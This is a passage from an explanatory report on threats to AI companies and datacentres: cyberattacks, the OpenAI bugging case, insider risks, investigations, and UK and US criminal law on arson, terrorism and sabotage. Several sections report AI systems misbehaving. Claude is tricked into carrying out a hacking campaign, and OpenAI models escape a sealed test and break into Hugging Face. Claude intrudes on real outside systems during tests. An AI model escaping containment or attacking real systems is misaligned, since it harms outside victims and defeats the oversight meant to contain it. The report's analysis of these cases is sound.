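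The NCSC said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. Good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers are mostly using AI to find old flaws that companies never fixed. According to Newsweek, the FBI said on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical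 infrastructure around the world since at least October.

The NCSC's two warnings were about organisations in general, and neither gave a count. They are good evidence that AI companies face more attempts than they did in the summer, but they don't show how many more or how many succeed. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change how quickly and widely attackers work, but probably not what they want.

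### The recording device at OpenAI

A company with excellent network security can still lose secrets to someone with a staff pass. On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room.

After a listening device was found in an OpenAI conference room, the company used its own AI models to work out what it was and where it had come from, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then referred the matter to the FBI. On 9 October agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him.

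The room had no camera when the device was installed. According to the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him going in and checking behind the television. He had allegedly also looked up meeting rooms and calendars on a workplace tool, and left a bag in another room containing his identification and a second recorder.

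Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and the complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

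Prosecutors have nevertheless pointed to Alfozan's links with the Saudi state. They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family and had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby for 12 October. The Saudi government paid for the wife's and baby's tickets, and a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Alfozan's lawyers answer that this man is a relative of his wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. His lawyer also said that the arrest came as a surprise and that Alfozan was proud to work at OpenAI, according to Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026).

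A judge refused the Saudi engineer bail because of a "significant" risk that he would fail to appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether he is guilty or whether the Saudi government was involved. The evidence that he handled the device looks strong if the footage shows what the FBI says it does. The evidence of a foreign sponsor is much weaker, since relatives and travel bookings can have innocent explanations.

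The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the judge was worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, a rival to OpenAI's models.

### Insiders who want to do damage

Ding stole secrets, and prosecutors say Alfozan tried to record them. Other insiders might want to stop the work. They already have a pass, know the building and may know which failure would be hardest to repair.

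One possible insider threat is a worker who has lost a job to automation, or who feels that it has made skills built over years worthless. The nearest case so far is a fire in April 2026 that caused an estimated $500 million of damage at a warehouse in Ontario, California. Federal prosecutors allege that Chamel Abdulkarim, who worked there, started the fire and filmed himself complaining about his pay. He did not mention AI. The case shows how much damage one angry employee can do, but it is weak evidence that automation will lead to more such attacks. Workplace arson existed long before AI, and police usually treat it as a labour dispute or an ordinary crime, so counter-terrorism officers may never hear of the warning signs.

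The other is an AI researcher who comes to believe the company is building something catastrophic. Several senior researchers have resigned from leading companies over safety, but there is no documented case of one planning or committing violence. The closest comparison may be Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked American government secrets because they thought the public should know.

A researcher who fears an AI project might leak information if the public has time to react. One who expects disaster within months, and thinks regulators won't act, might decide to damage the project instead. No researcher is known to have done this so far. Researchers with these fears have resigned, talked to journalists and advised legislators. A company that treats its internal critics as suspects gives them less reason to raise concerns with a manager. Requiring two people to approve any access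 to the model weights is a better precaution, because it works against spies, thieves and idealists without anyone having to guess an employee's motives.

### How police investigate a hack

If an AI company in the UK discovers that someone has been copying files from its network, it can call the NCSC for technical help. The National Crime Agency investigates the most serious hacks, and regional police units take many of the others. If the intruder may have taken personal data, the company normally has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. Model weights are probably not personal data in most cases, so if only weights were stolen, the company might not have to report the theft under that rule. In the United States, the company would normally call the FBI, and CISA could help it recover.

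Police depend on the victim to report the crime, but a company may not do so for fear of publicity or a fall in its share price. The American cases suggest that large AI companies do talk to the government. Anthropic told federal officials about Cathedral, and OpenAI took its recording device to the FBI within days.

After an intrusion, a company can usually restore its service without destroying the evidence detectives need, if technicians work in the right order. They first disconnect the affected machines from the network but leave them switched on, because a computer's working memory may hold the intruder's programs or passwords and is erased when the power goes off. They copy the memory, then the disks, and save the logs, which many systems overwrite after a few weeks. The company can then rebuild the service on clean machines while investigators study the copies.

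Investigators take a hash of each copy, just as a company might for its model weights. If the defence later suggests that someone altered the evidence, the prosecution can recalculate the hash in court. This work is harder in shared datacentres, because one machine may hold the data of several customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the case.

Letting an intruder carry on for a while sometimes helps investigators. If the FBI is right, OpenAI got some of its best evidence against Alfozan by installing a camera after it found the device. Investigators can watch a hacker in the same way to learn what the hacker wants and where they send it. But waiting also gives the hacker more time to copy data, so few companies would agree to it if the hacker could reach the model weights.

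Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, takes much longer. The address an attack comes from usually belongs to another victim or a rented server. Investigators look for things hackers reuse, such as code, servers and online accounts, and for mistakes, such as logging in once from home. They may then link the attack to a known group, but still not know which person carried it out or who paid for it. AI tools probably make it harder to link an attack to a group, because if gangs and governments all run the same free software, their attacks will leave similar traces.

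Hackers who use a commercial AI model leave their instructions with its owner, which sometimes helps the company detect them. In 2025 Anthropic's routine monitoring found that someone was using Claude to break into other organisations. The hackers had tricked Claude into helping by presenting the work as a legitimate security test. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people occasionally typed something like "Yes, continue", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators*. Anthropic notified American officials, and investigators attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group.

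Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. The Express Tribune pointed out that Anthropic published a detailed narrative but not the technical data others would need to confirm it. There are good reasons to keep such data private, since the hackers could learn from it how they were caught, but a court would need more evidence.

Many hackers live in countries that will not extradite them. Prosecutors may charge them anyway, which lets police arrest them if they travel. In November 2026, Italy extradited a Kazakh suspected of ransomware attacks. Police can also work with other countries to seize servers that a hacking group rents abroad, and governments can impose sanctions that make it harder for the group to collect ransoms. None of this recovers stolen weights, because a thief can copy the files and nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

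### When the intruder is an escaped AI agent

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, reported that an AI system had attacked it without human direction. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the system was its own. OpenAI had been running its models through a security test in a sealed environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, picked Hugging Face as a useful target, and broke in with stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw, according to The Record.

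Anthropic then checked its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. It found three in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, McKerchar reported in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. That is about one run in 47,000, but a company that runs tests on this scale should expect a few. In these cases someone had left a path to the internet open by mistake, so the models did not force their way out. They treated what they found there as part of the exercise.

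The earliest of the three intrusions was in April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. Nobody detected them at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026). McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, sees both companies' cases mainly as failures of containment and argues that ordinary security measures still determine whether such an attack succeeds. That is sensible advice for potential victims, but it doesn't help a detective trace the attack.

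The usual assumptions of an investigation don't hold when an AI agent escapes a test and breaks into another system. Detectives normally look for someone who stood to gain from the attack and meant to carry it out. In this case nobody gains, and the engineers who set the test may not have known that the agent had escaped. The best evidence is the record of the model's actions and written reasoning, which belongs to the company that police might be investigating. Police would want the company to preserve its records at once and an independent expert to examine them.

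Speed matters more than in most hacking cases, because an AI agent can move on to other targets while detectives are still tracing the first attack. If the agent is part of a company's test, the company can switch it off once it knows what the agent is doing. A police force or security agency that suspects an AI agent should ask the leading AI companies on the first day whether any of their tests could be responsible. This takes a few phone calls if the force or agency already has an out-of-hours contact at each company.

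## Which crimes an attack involves

Once police know who attacked a datacentre, prosecutors have to decide which crime it was. The decision depends heavily on the attacker's motive, and it affects how long police can hold a suspect and how long an offender stays in prison.

Suppose someone sets fire to electrical equipment beside an AI datacentre in England at two in the morning. The fire causes £2 million of damage, cuts off some customers and stops work on an extension next door, but injures nobody. The culprit could be a neighbour angry about the noise, an anarchist cell, a hired saboteur, or a protester who only wanted to stop the building work.

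All four have committed arson, which in England and Wales means criminal damage by fire and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Prosecutors must prove that the culprit intended to damage someone else's property or knowingly took the risk, but they don't have to prove a motive. If the culprit also intended to endanger life or was reckless about doing so, the charge is aggravated arson, which usually brings a longer sentence. That charge would be much easier to prove if technicians were working a night shift at the site.

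The protester's good intentions are not a defence. In 2024 the Court of Appeal largely ruled out an argument some climate activists had used, that a building's owner would have consented to the damage if they had known the facts about climate change. If the protester had sat in front of a digger instead, the likely charge would have been aggravated trespass, which has a maximum sentence of three months in prison.

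### When the fire is terrorism in Britain

Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism as the use or threat of action that meets three conditions:

- It involves serious violence against a person or serious damage to property, endangers someone else's life, creates a serious risk to public health or safety, or is designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system.
- It is meant to influence a government or an intergovernmental body, or to intimidate the public or a section of it.
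- Its purpose is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

If the attacker uses firearms or explosives, prosecutors don't have to prove that the attack was meant to influence a government or intimidate the public, but they still have to prove that it was meant to advance a cause.

The £2 million of damage is presumably serious, so the classification depends on motive. The neighbour wants quiet at night and has no wider cause. Even a neighbour who hoped to frighten the council into refusing the extension would not be trying to influence a "government" as the Act uses the word, which covers national and devolved governments but not councils.

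The anarchist cell has probably committed terrorism, especially if it posts a statement demanding that ministers stop supporting AI. If its aim were instead to put one company out of business, terrorism would be harder to prove, because prosecutors would have to show that the cell also meant to intimidate a section of the public, such as people who work in the industry.

Which crime the protester commits could depend on their aim. Someone who only wants to delay one building is putting pressure on a developer, while someone who wants the delay to force a change in national planning policy is trying to influence the government. In the second case, if the damage is serious, the law makes no exception for people who think of themselves as protesters.

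The reference to electronic systems matters for datacentres because an attacker who burns a cheap fibre cable may do little damage to property but still intend to cut off thousands of users. The same words cover hacking. When the Act came into force, Pinsent Masons' *UK law makes hacking an act of terrorism* pointed out that a hack counts as terrorism only if it also meets the conditions about influence and cause, so an ordinary ransomware gang is not a terrorist group.

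Britain has no offence called simply "terrorism", so prosecutors usually charge an arson attack as arson, and the judge decides at sentencing whether it had a "terrorist connection". Prosecutors can also charge someone with preparing acts of terrorism. This offence carries up to life in prison and allows police to intervene before anyone starts a fire.

### When it is sabotage

The saboteur's fire may be an offence under section 12 of the National Security Act 2023. Prosecutors have to prove that:

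1. the saboteur's conduct damaged an asset;
2. the saboteur intended the damage or was reckless about it;
3. the saboteur's purpose was one they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom;
4. the conduct was linked to a foreign power.

The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and the Attorney General must consent to the prosecution. The link to a foreign power can run through intermediaries, so a recruit who has dealt only with a stranger on Telegram can be guilty if the signs of that link were obvious. A volunteer who acts alone to benefit a foreign state can also be guilty.

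Whether an attack harms Britain is less certain. A fire that took government services offline would clearly count as harm, but one that interrupted a commercial chatbot for an afternoon might not, unless prosecutors could show that whoever paid the saboteur wanted to weaken the country. Prosecutors can avoid having to prove harm to Britain by charging arson, which also carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. They did so with the men who lit the Leyton warehouse fire.

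The Act defines damage to include temporary interference and any loss of access, function or reliability, and it defines assets to include electronic systems and information. A saboteur who shuts down a datacentre's cooling from a laptop could therefore face the same charge as one who sets fire to the building.

### Hacking and stolen model weights

Most British hackers who aren't working for a foreign state would be charged under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Getting into a computer without permission carries up to two years in prison, or five if the hacker meant to commit another serious crime. Deliberately or recklessly impairing a computer carries up to ten. A hack that causes or risks serious damage to the economy, the environment or essential services carries up to 14 years, or life if it creates a significant risk of death or injury or of serious damage to national security. A hacker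 who disabled a datacentre that a hospital relied on could be guilty of the most serious offence even if no patient died.

Only a person who knew that their actions were unauthorised can commit these offences. If an engineer's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems without the engineer's knowledge, the engineer has probably not committed any of them.

English courts don't treat confidential information as property that can be stolen, so an employee who copies model weights is not guilty of theft, although one who took the company's drive would be. Prosecutors would have to charge the employee with computer misuse or fraud by abuse of position instead. If the employee copied the weights for a foreign power, prosecutors could use the National Security Act's specific offence of obtaining trade secrets.

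Under American federal law, stealing a trade secret for a rival company carries up to ten years in prison, and stealing one to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of both offences.

### Domestic terrorism in the United States

If the same fire happened in Virginia, US law would apply. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as acts that are dangerous to human life, break federal or state criminal law, and take place mainly in the United States. The acts must also appear intended to intimidate a civilian population, to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to affect how a government acts by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.

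Unlike the British definition, this one requires danger to people, though nobody has to be injured. Setting fire to an occupied datacentre endangers the technicians and probably the firefighters, so the anarchist cell's fire could qualify. Burning an unattended cable in a field might not, even if it did far more damage.

Congress defined domestic terrorism without making it a federal crime. The definition helps the FBI decide what to investigate and lets judges issue search warrants that apply outside their own districts, but prosecutors have to charge other crimes. Supporters of a separate federal offence say the law should treat a bomber inspired by a domestic cause as seriously as one who works for a foreign group. Opponents reply that the existing penalties are already severe, and that a government could use the new offence against political movements it dislikes. Some states have made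 domestic terrorism a crime, and Georgia's offence covers attacks on critical infrastructure.

All four culprits in Virginia could face the same federal charge of arson against property used in interstate commerce, which carries five to 20 years in prison if nobody is hurt. The saboteur could face another ten years for acting as an undeclared agent of a foreign government. The table compares the maximum penalties for the main kinds of attack, excluding those under American state law.

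| What the attacker did | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged a datacentre by fire, injuring nobody | Life | 20 years |
| Did the same for a foreign state | Life | 20 years, plus 10 as an undeclared agent |
| Caused major damage to a substation without using fire | 10 years | 20 years |
| Deliberately damaged a computer system by hacking | 10 years | 10 years for a first offence |
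| Killed someone by hacking | Life | Life |
| Took trade secrets for a rival company | No specific offence | 10 years |
| Took trade secrets for a foreign state | 14 years | 15 years |

### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Two sets of prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama over the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, and neither has charged him with terrorism.

The federal charges are attempting to damage property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts a petrol bomb as a firearm. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he meant to kill anybody for either charge.

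California prosecutors have brought eight charges against the man accused of attacking Sam Altman. The most serious are two counts of attempted murder, and the others include attempted arson and possession of an incendiary device. Planned attempted murder carries a life sentence with the possibility of parole. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life". The defendant's public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

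The damage supports Ward's description, since the fire burned the top of a driveway gate. But attempted murder depends on what the attacker intended. Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama planned for weeks, drove from Texas with a gun, and wanted to kill the people in the house, either inside or after forcing them out. If the document in which he allegedly admits trying to kill Altman is genuine, it will be hard to persuade a jury that he meant only to damage the gate.

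He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Judge Kenneth Wine later refused to release him, saying the defendant might well be seriously ill but the court had to protect the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. His lawyers asked whether the case would have gone the same way if the alleged victim had not been a billionaire. The prosecutor called the suggestion offensive.

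His mental health could decide the state case. Ward says he was suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial and a judge may eventually dismiss the charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the defence was not asking for diversion at that stage, and that the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Diversion would not end the federal case.

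The federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, said in April that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The attack plainly endangered life, but it is less clear that he had that intention, because the document allegedly called for killing executives and investors, who are not officials. Missakian could argue instead that the attack was meant to intimidate a civilian population. British prosecutors would probably find the case easier to prove, since they would need to show only that he meant to intimidate "a section of the public", such as people who run AI companies, to advance an ideological cause.

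### The balloons in Amsterdam

Unlike the attack on Altman's home, which endangered people, Extinction Rebellion's action in Amsterdam in July 2026 targeted the concrete foundations of a datacentre. At night, activists threw dozens of balloons over the fence of a building site near Sloterdijk station, where the British company Pure Data Centres Group is building the datacentre for Microsoft. They hoped the liquid in the balloons would eat into the foundations and rust the steel inside them. 24 Канал's *Кислотная атака на дата-центр Microsoft в Амстердаме* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by the technology site The Register, says the company found no damage to the foundations and no delay to the work. The company reported the activists to the authorities and planned to sue.

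Like the arsonists at Meudon, the group had mixed reasons. It objected to the site's use of electricity and water, to AI taking jobs and using artists' work without permission, and to Microsoft's alleged storage of Palestinians' phone calls for the Israeli army. It also accused the developer of getting round Amsterdam's ban on very large datacentres by splitting the project into three towers.

This looks like attempted criminal damage and would be hard to call terrorism. The foundations survived, and an unfinished building has no working computers to disrupt. A British prosecutor could argue that the group threatened serious damage, since it promised more such actions, but would also have to show that the group meant to influence a government or intimidate the public. European Union law has a stricter test for attacks on property. It requires both a terrorist aim and extensive destruction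 likely to endanger life or cause major economic loss.

If the mixture had worked and the company had needed to demolish a tower, the answer under British law could have been different, even though the activists would have had the same beliefs and used the same balloons.

### Palestine Action and the argument over property damage

British courts have already dealt with protesters who caused serious damage. The group Palestine Action attacked companies it accused of arming Israel, especially the British subsidiary of the Israeli weapons manufacturer Elbit Systems. In July 2025 the government banned the group as a terrorist organisation. The ban made it a crime to belong to the group or invite support for it, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Displaying a sign that suggests support carries up to six months.

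In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban on Palestine Action unlawful. The judges thought most of what the group did was not serious, widespread or sustained enough to justify a ban, according to Solicitor News' *High Court declares Palestine action ban unlawful in blow to ministers*. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 15 June. The Supreme Court heard an appeal on 4 and 5 November and reserved its judgment. By then police had arrested more than 3,000 people for supporting the group, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

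Huda Ammori, the co-founder who brought the case, argues that only three of the group's 385 actions over five years met the definition of terrorism. All three damaged defence companies' premises, in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol. In *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Court of Appeal gave more weight to what the group might do next. It described the group as a covert organisation of secret cells whose attacks were becoming more serious, and said that the home secretary was best placed to judge the risk.

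The judges accepted that the ban would discourage some people from lawful protest, and that it was unusual to ban a group whose main aim was to damage property rather than hurt people. But they thought ordinary prosecutions were not enough, because these punish individuals after an attack and leave the organisation intact, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026) explains.

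The Supreme Court may not settle whether property damage can be terrorism. Kosmin (2026) notes that in the lower courts Ammori did not dispute that the group was "concerned in terrorism" as the law defines it. She argued that the government should not have banned it. Even if she wins, someone who burns a datacentre to change government policy will still meet the definition of terrorism in section 1.

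The definition has already lengthened prison terms. On 12 June a judge sentenced four Palestine Action activists for a raid on Elbit's Bristol factory in August 2024, when the group was still legal. The raid did £1.2 million of damage. The Bristol Cable (2026) calls this the first known case in which a British court found that criminal damage had a terrorist connection. The judge relied on the seriousness of the damage and the activists' aim of influencing British policy towards Israel, according to AEJ UK's *Palestine Action activists sentenced for alleged “terrorism connection”*.

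In the same month as the raid, five other activists from the group broke windows and threw red paint at a Barclays branch in Burnley. A different judge decided they should not be sentenced as terrorists (Garden Court Chambers' *Palestine Action ‘Barclays five’ activists will not be sentenced as terrorists*). The two sets of activists had much the same cause, so the most likely explanation is that broken windows were not serious enough to be treated as terrorism.

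Amnesty International UK's *Terrorist sentence for Palestine Action activist marks 'dangerous' move* objects that prosecutors wanted to make an example of the Bristol activists and set a precedent for other direct action. The objection has force because courts can already punish criminal damage severely, and most people understand terrorism to mean violence against people. The best reply is that an attack on property can hurt people who are nowhere near it, as when Berlin residents lost their heating in January. But such an attack may already qualify as terrorism because it creates a serious risk to public health or safety, so the words "serious damage to property" are needed mainly for attacks that put nobody at risk.

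If Parliament removed property damage from the definition, most politically motivated attacks on working datacentres would still qualify as attempts to disrupt an electronic system. The change would mainly protect people who damage unfinished sites, offices and arms factories.

### What the label changes

In an ordinary arson case, English police can hold a suspect for up to four days before charging them, with a court's approval. In a terrorism or state threats case, they can ask for up to 14 days. They can also arrest someone they reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism without first identifying a particular offence. These powers help when a suspect's phones are encrypted or the organiser is abroad, but they could also keep an innocent protester in a cell for two weeks. Relatives and friends who know about a planned terrorist attack and don't tell police can be jailed for up to ten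 years.

American police have no equivalent power to delay charges, but the law makes it harder for people charged with federal arson to get bail. The offence is on a list of terrorism-related crimes for which judges start by presuming that the defendant should stay in custody, whatever the motive.

In England, a finding of a terrorist connection makes an offence more serious for sentencing and delays release, but it doesn't raise the maximum sentence. A terrorist prisoner normally serves at least two thirds of the sentence and then has to satisfy the Parole Board, while most other prisoners are released earlier and automatically. An offender sentenced to a year or more must keep police informed of details such as address and foreign travel for at least ten years after release.

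Press reports give different totals for the Bristol sentences, probably because of one of these effects, the extra year of supervision after release that the law adds to each sentence of this kind. ARY News' *UK jails Palestine Action activists or Israeli firm raid* gives terms of between four years eight months and seven years eight months, which add up to about 22 years, while the Bristol Cable gives a total of 26 years. The longest term went to a man who had also seriously injured a police officer.

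The effect in the United States can be much larger. Federal sentencing guidelines contain a terrorism adjustment for certain crimes, including arson, that were meant to influence or retaliate against a government, even if they didn't endanger human life. For a first offender who burned a datacentre, the guidelines would ordinarily suggest about five years, which is the minimum sentence. With the adjustment, they suggest at least 17 and a half years, close to the maximum of 20. Judges can give shorter sentences. In 2021, one applied the adjustment to Jessica Reznicek, who had damaged an unfinished oil pipeline without hurting anyone, and sentenced her to eight years.

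The label can also determine which insurer pays for the £2 million fire. A normal property policy should cover a fire set by the angry neighbour, and probably one set by the protester. British commercial policies often exclude terrorism, so the owner may need separate cover for the anarchist cell's fire. Pool Re, which reinsures much of that cover, uses a 1993 definition that is narrower than the criminal one. It requires the attacker to be acting for, or in connection with, an organisation that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence a government. A judge could therefore sentence a lone arsonist as a terrorist for a fire that the terrorism policy does not cover.

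The saboteur's fire could lead to the longest insurance dispute, because most policies exclude acts of war and insurers may disagree about whether arson paid for by a foreign state counts as one. In 2023 an American appeals court ruled that a war exclusion did not bar the drug company Merck's claim for losses from NotPetya, a cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia. Many insurers have since rewritten their cyber policies to exclude some attacks by states.

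In the United States, the federal government shares insurers' terrorism losses only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack. An attack that endangers only property or infrastructure can qualify, so a datacentre fire could be terrorism under the insurance law but not under the criminal definition. But certification is not automatic, and the Treasury did not certify even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

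## Finding attackers before they act

Prosecutors usually use these laws after an attack. In three American cases, police arrested people who had not yet hurt anyone, and each investigation began when a member of the public reported something worrying.

### Three plots and the people who reported them

On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, someone told the FBI about posts on MyMilitia.com, a forum for people organising militias. A user called "Dionysus" had written of a "little experiment" that would "draw a lot of heat". When another user asked what outcome he wanted, he answered "death". An informant gave the FBI Dionysus's email address, which belonged to Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Charged With Intent to Attack Data Centers*.

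Later that month Pendley told a second informant that he planned to blow up an Amazon datacentre. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and provoke the government into a reaction that would turn Americans against it. No single datacentre carries close to that share of the internet, but a bomb could have killed the technicians on shift. In February he sent the informant a list of possible targets, and the informant offered to help him get explosives. The supplier he met at the end of March was an undercover FBI employee. On 8 April the employee gave him harmless devices, and agents arrested him after he loaded them into his car. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*.

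Critics of operations like this one say that police help create the crime they then prosecute. Pendley never had any explosives, and nobody can know whether he would have found a real supplier. But he had described his plan before the informant offered to help, and agents later found disguises and flashcards about the attack at his home. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to consider entrapment, the defence that government agents talked someone into a crime that person was not already inclined to commit.

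In the second case, in February 2025, a caller told a police officer in Ashland City, Tennessee, that a friend, 25-year-old Ethan Early, wanted to burn down one of Elon Musk's datacentres and had started buying materials for an incendiary compound. Musk's company xAI runs a supercomputer in Memphis, about 200 miles away. When the officer visited, Early said that friends had talked him out of the idea, that he had thrown the materials away and that he was ashamed. Associated Press' *A 25-year-old man is charged with an act of terrorism* (2025) reported that police arrested him and that he was jailed, with bail set at $500,000.

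If Early was telling the truth, his friends had ended the plot before the police arrived, but the officer could hardly rely on his word alone. Even so, charging a man with terrorism when he says he had already given up the plot might discourage other worried friends from calling the police.

The third case was much larger. On 10 June 2026 a mother in Danville, Ohio, rang her cousin, the chief deputy at the county sheriff's office. Her 19-year-old son, Tycen Proper, had spent about $3,000 on guns, camping gear and other equipment and wouldn't tell her why, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Arrest of Calimesa Man on Terror Charges Shocks Neighbors*. The family had taken his guns off the property. In recordings obtained by ABC News for *How a mother's phone calls to police* (2026), she told a dispatcher that he wanted to leave that weekend with a group to "fight the corrupt government". She had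 also seen a pin on Washington in his phone's map, and she urged deputies to read his messages.

The sheriff's office called the FBI the next day. Agents searched the phone and found group chats about attacking a cage-fighting show on the White House lawn, which was three days away. Prosecutors allege that the group planned to fly explosive drones into the event and shoot officials as they fled. The FBI arrested five men in four states that weekend (U.S. Department of Justice, *Five men arrested & charged in plot*). By July prosecutors had charged eight (U.S. Department of Justice, *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*). Proper and one other had pleaded not guilty, according to *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot* (Smyth, 2026). All eight are presumed innocent unless convicted.

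The group's target was not a datacentre. According to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads*, its complaints included "data centers taking up all the water in communities", alongside government corruption and the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files. Members also discussed power grids as possible targets. The case shows that anger about datacentres can be part of a much wider hostility to the government, but not that this anger alone would have led these men to violence.

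It is also hard to say how close they came to carrying out an attack. Tucker (2026), in *FBI disrupts a planned attack on the White House UFC cage-fighting show*, found no clear answer in the court records. About 20 people took part in the chats, and none of the members had travelled to Washington when the mother called. The federal prosecutor in Ohio thought one or more of them would probably have driven there.

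### What the tips had in common

All three people reported that someone seemed about to do something, not that someone held an opinion about datacentres. In Tennessee and Ohio, they also knew about purchases, and they knew the suspect well enough to tell that this was out of character or alarming. None of them knew the whole plan. Proper's mother, for example, told the dispatcher she didn't know what he wanted to do, but she knew about the guns, the trip and the strangers online.

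Psychologists call it "leakage" when someone planning violence reveals the plan to other people. In the 1990s the US Secret Service studied people who had attacked or tried to attack public figures. Hardly any had sent their target a threat, but many had talked about their plans or their target to relatives, friends or colleagues. A police force that watches only for threats sent to datacentres and executives would miss many of the most dangerous people.

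Ordinary local officers took two of the three calls. The Ohio call could easily have been dropped if the dispatcher had treated it as a family argument, and it helped that the mother had a relative in the sheriff's office. Other parents don't have that connection, so it matters that call handlers in small police forces know when to contact the FBI or, in Britain, Counter Terrorism Policing.

Three cases are too few to show how police find most plots. The FBI may be less willing to publicise plots it finds through secret surveillance, and nobody knows how many plotters confided in a friend who kept quiet. Members of lawful campaign groups may be among those best placed to notice a change in a fellow member. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home, had regularly posted on the chat server of a group that wants to pause AI development, according to The Soufan Center's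 *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). The group has distanced itself from the attack.

### Judging a threat by what someone does

Threat assessment means working out how likely a particular person is to attack. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends that analysts focus on whether a person has a specific target, has carried out reconnaissance, is capable of an attack and is moving towards action, rather than on opposition to AI alone. The table applies these signs to the three cases. The details of the second and third cases are allegations.

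| Sign | Pendley, 2021 | Early, 2025 | White House group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific target | An Amazon datacentre, chosen from a list | xAI's site in Memphis | One event on a fixed date |
| Reconnaissance | Hand-drawn map | None reported | Maps marked with positions for snipers and drones |
| Capability | Guns, but no explosives | Had begun buying materials | Rifles, ammunition and at least one drone |
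| Movement towards action | Collected what he thought were bombs | Bought materials, then said he had stopped | Planned to travel that weekend |

No single sign is enough, because many people own rifles and a journalist may have a map of a datacentre. Someone who has a target, has studied it and is buying equipment needs urgent attention, whatever they think about AI. A person who shows none of the four signs probably doesn't need it, even if they write that all datacentres should burn.

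The Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremism, says many counter-terrorism systems look for known organisations, suspicious payments or a clear ideology. A resident furious about one planning decision may have no link to any of these. In Britain, officials received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana under Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism, before he murdered three girls in Southport in 2024. A government review later found that they had closed his case too soon, partly because they gave too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology.

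Instead of arresting someone after an assessment, officers can visit them, warn them, ask a doctor to see them, or return a month later. In Britain they can also offer support through Prevent, which the person can refuse. These options suit people like Early, who may have frightened themselves as much as anyone else, but they are much less suitable when an attack is three days away.

### Counting threats online

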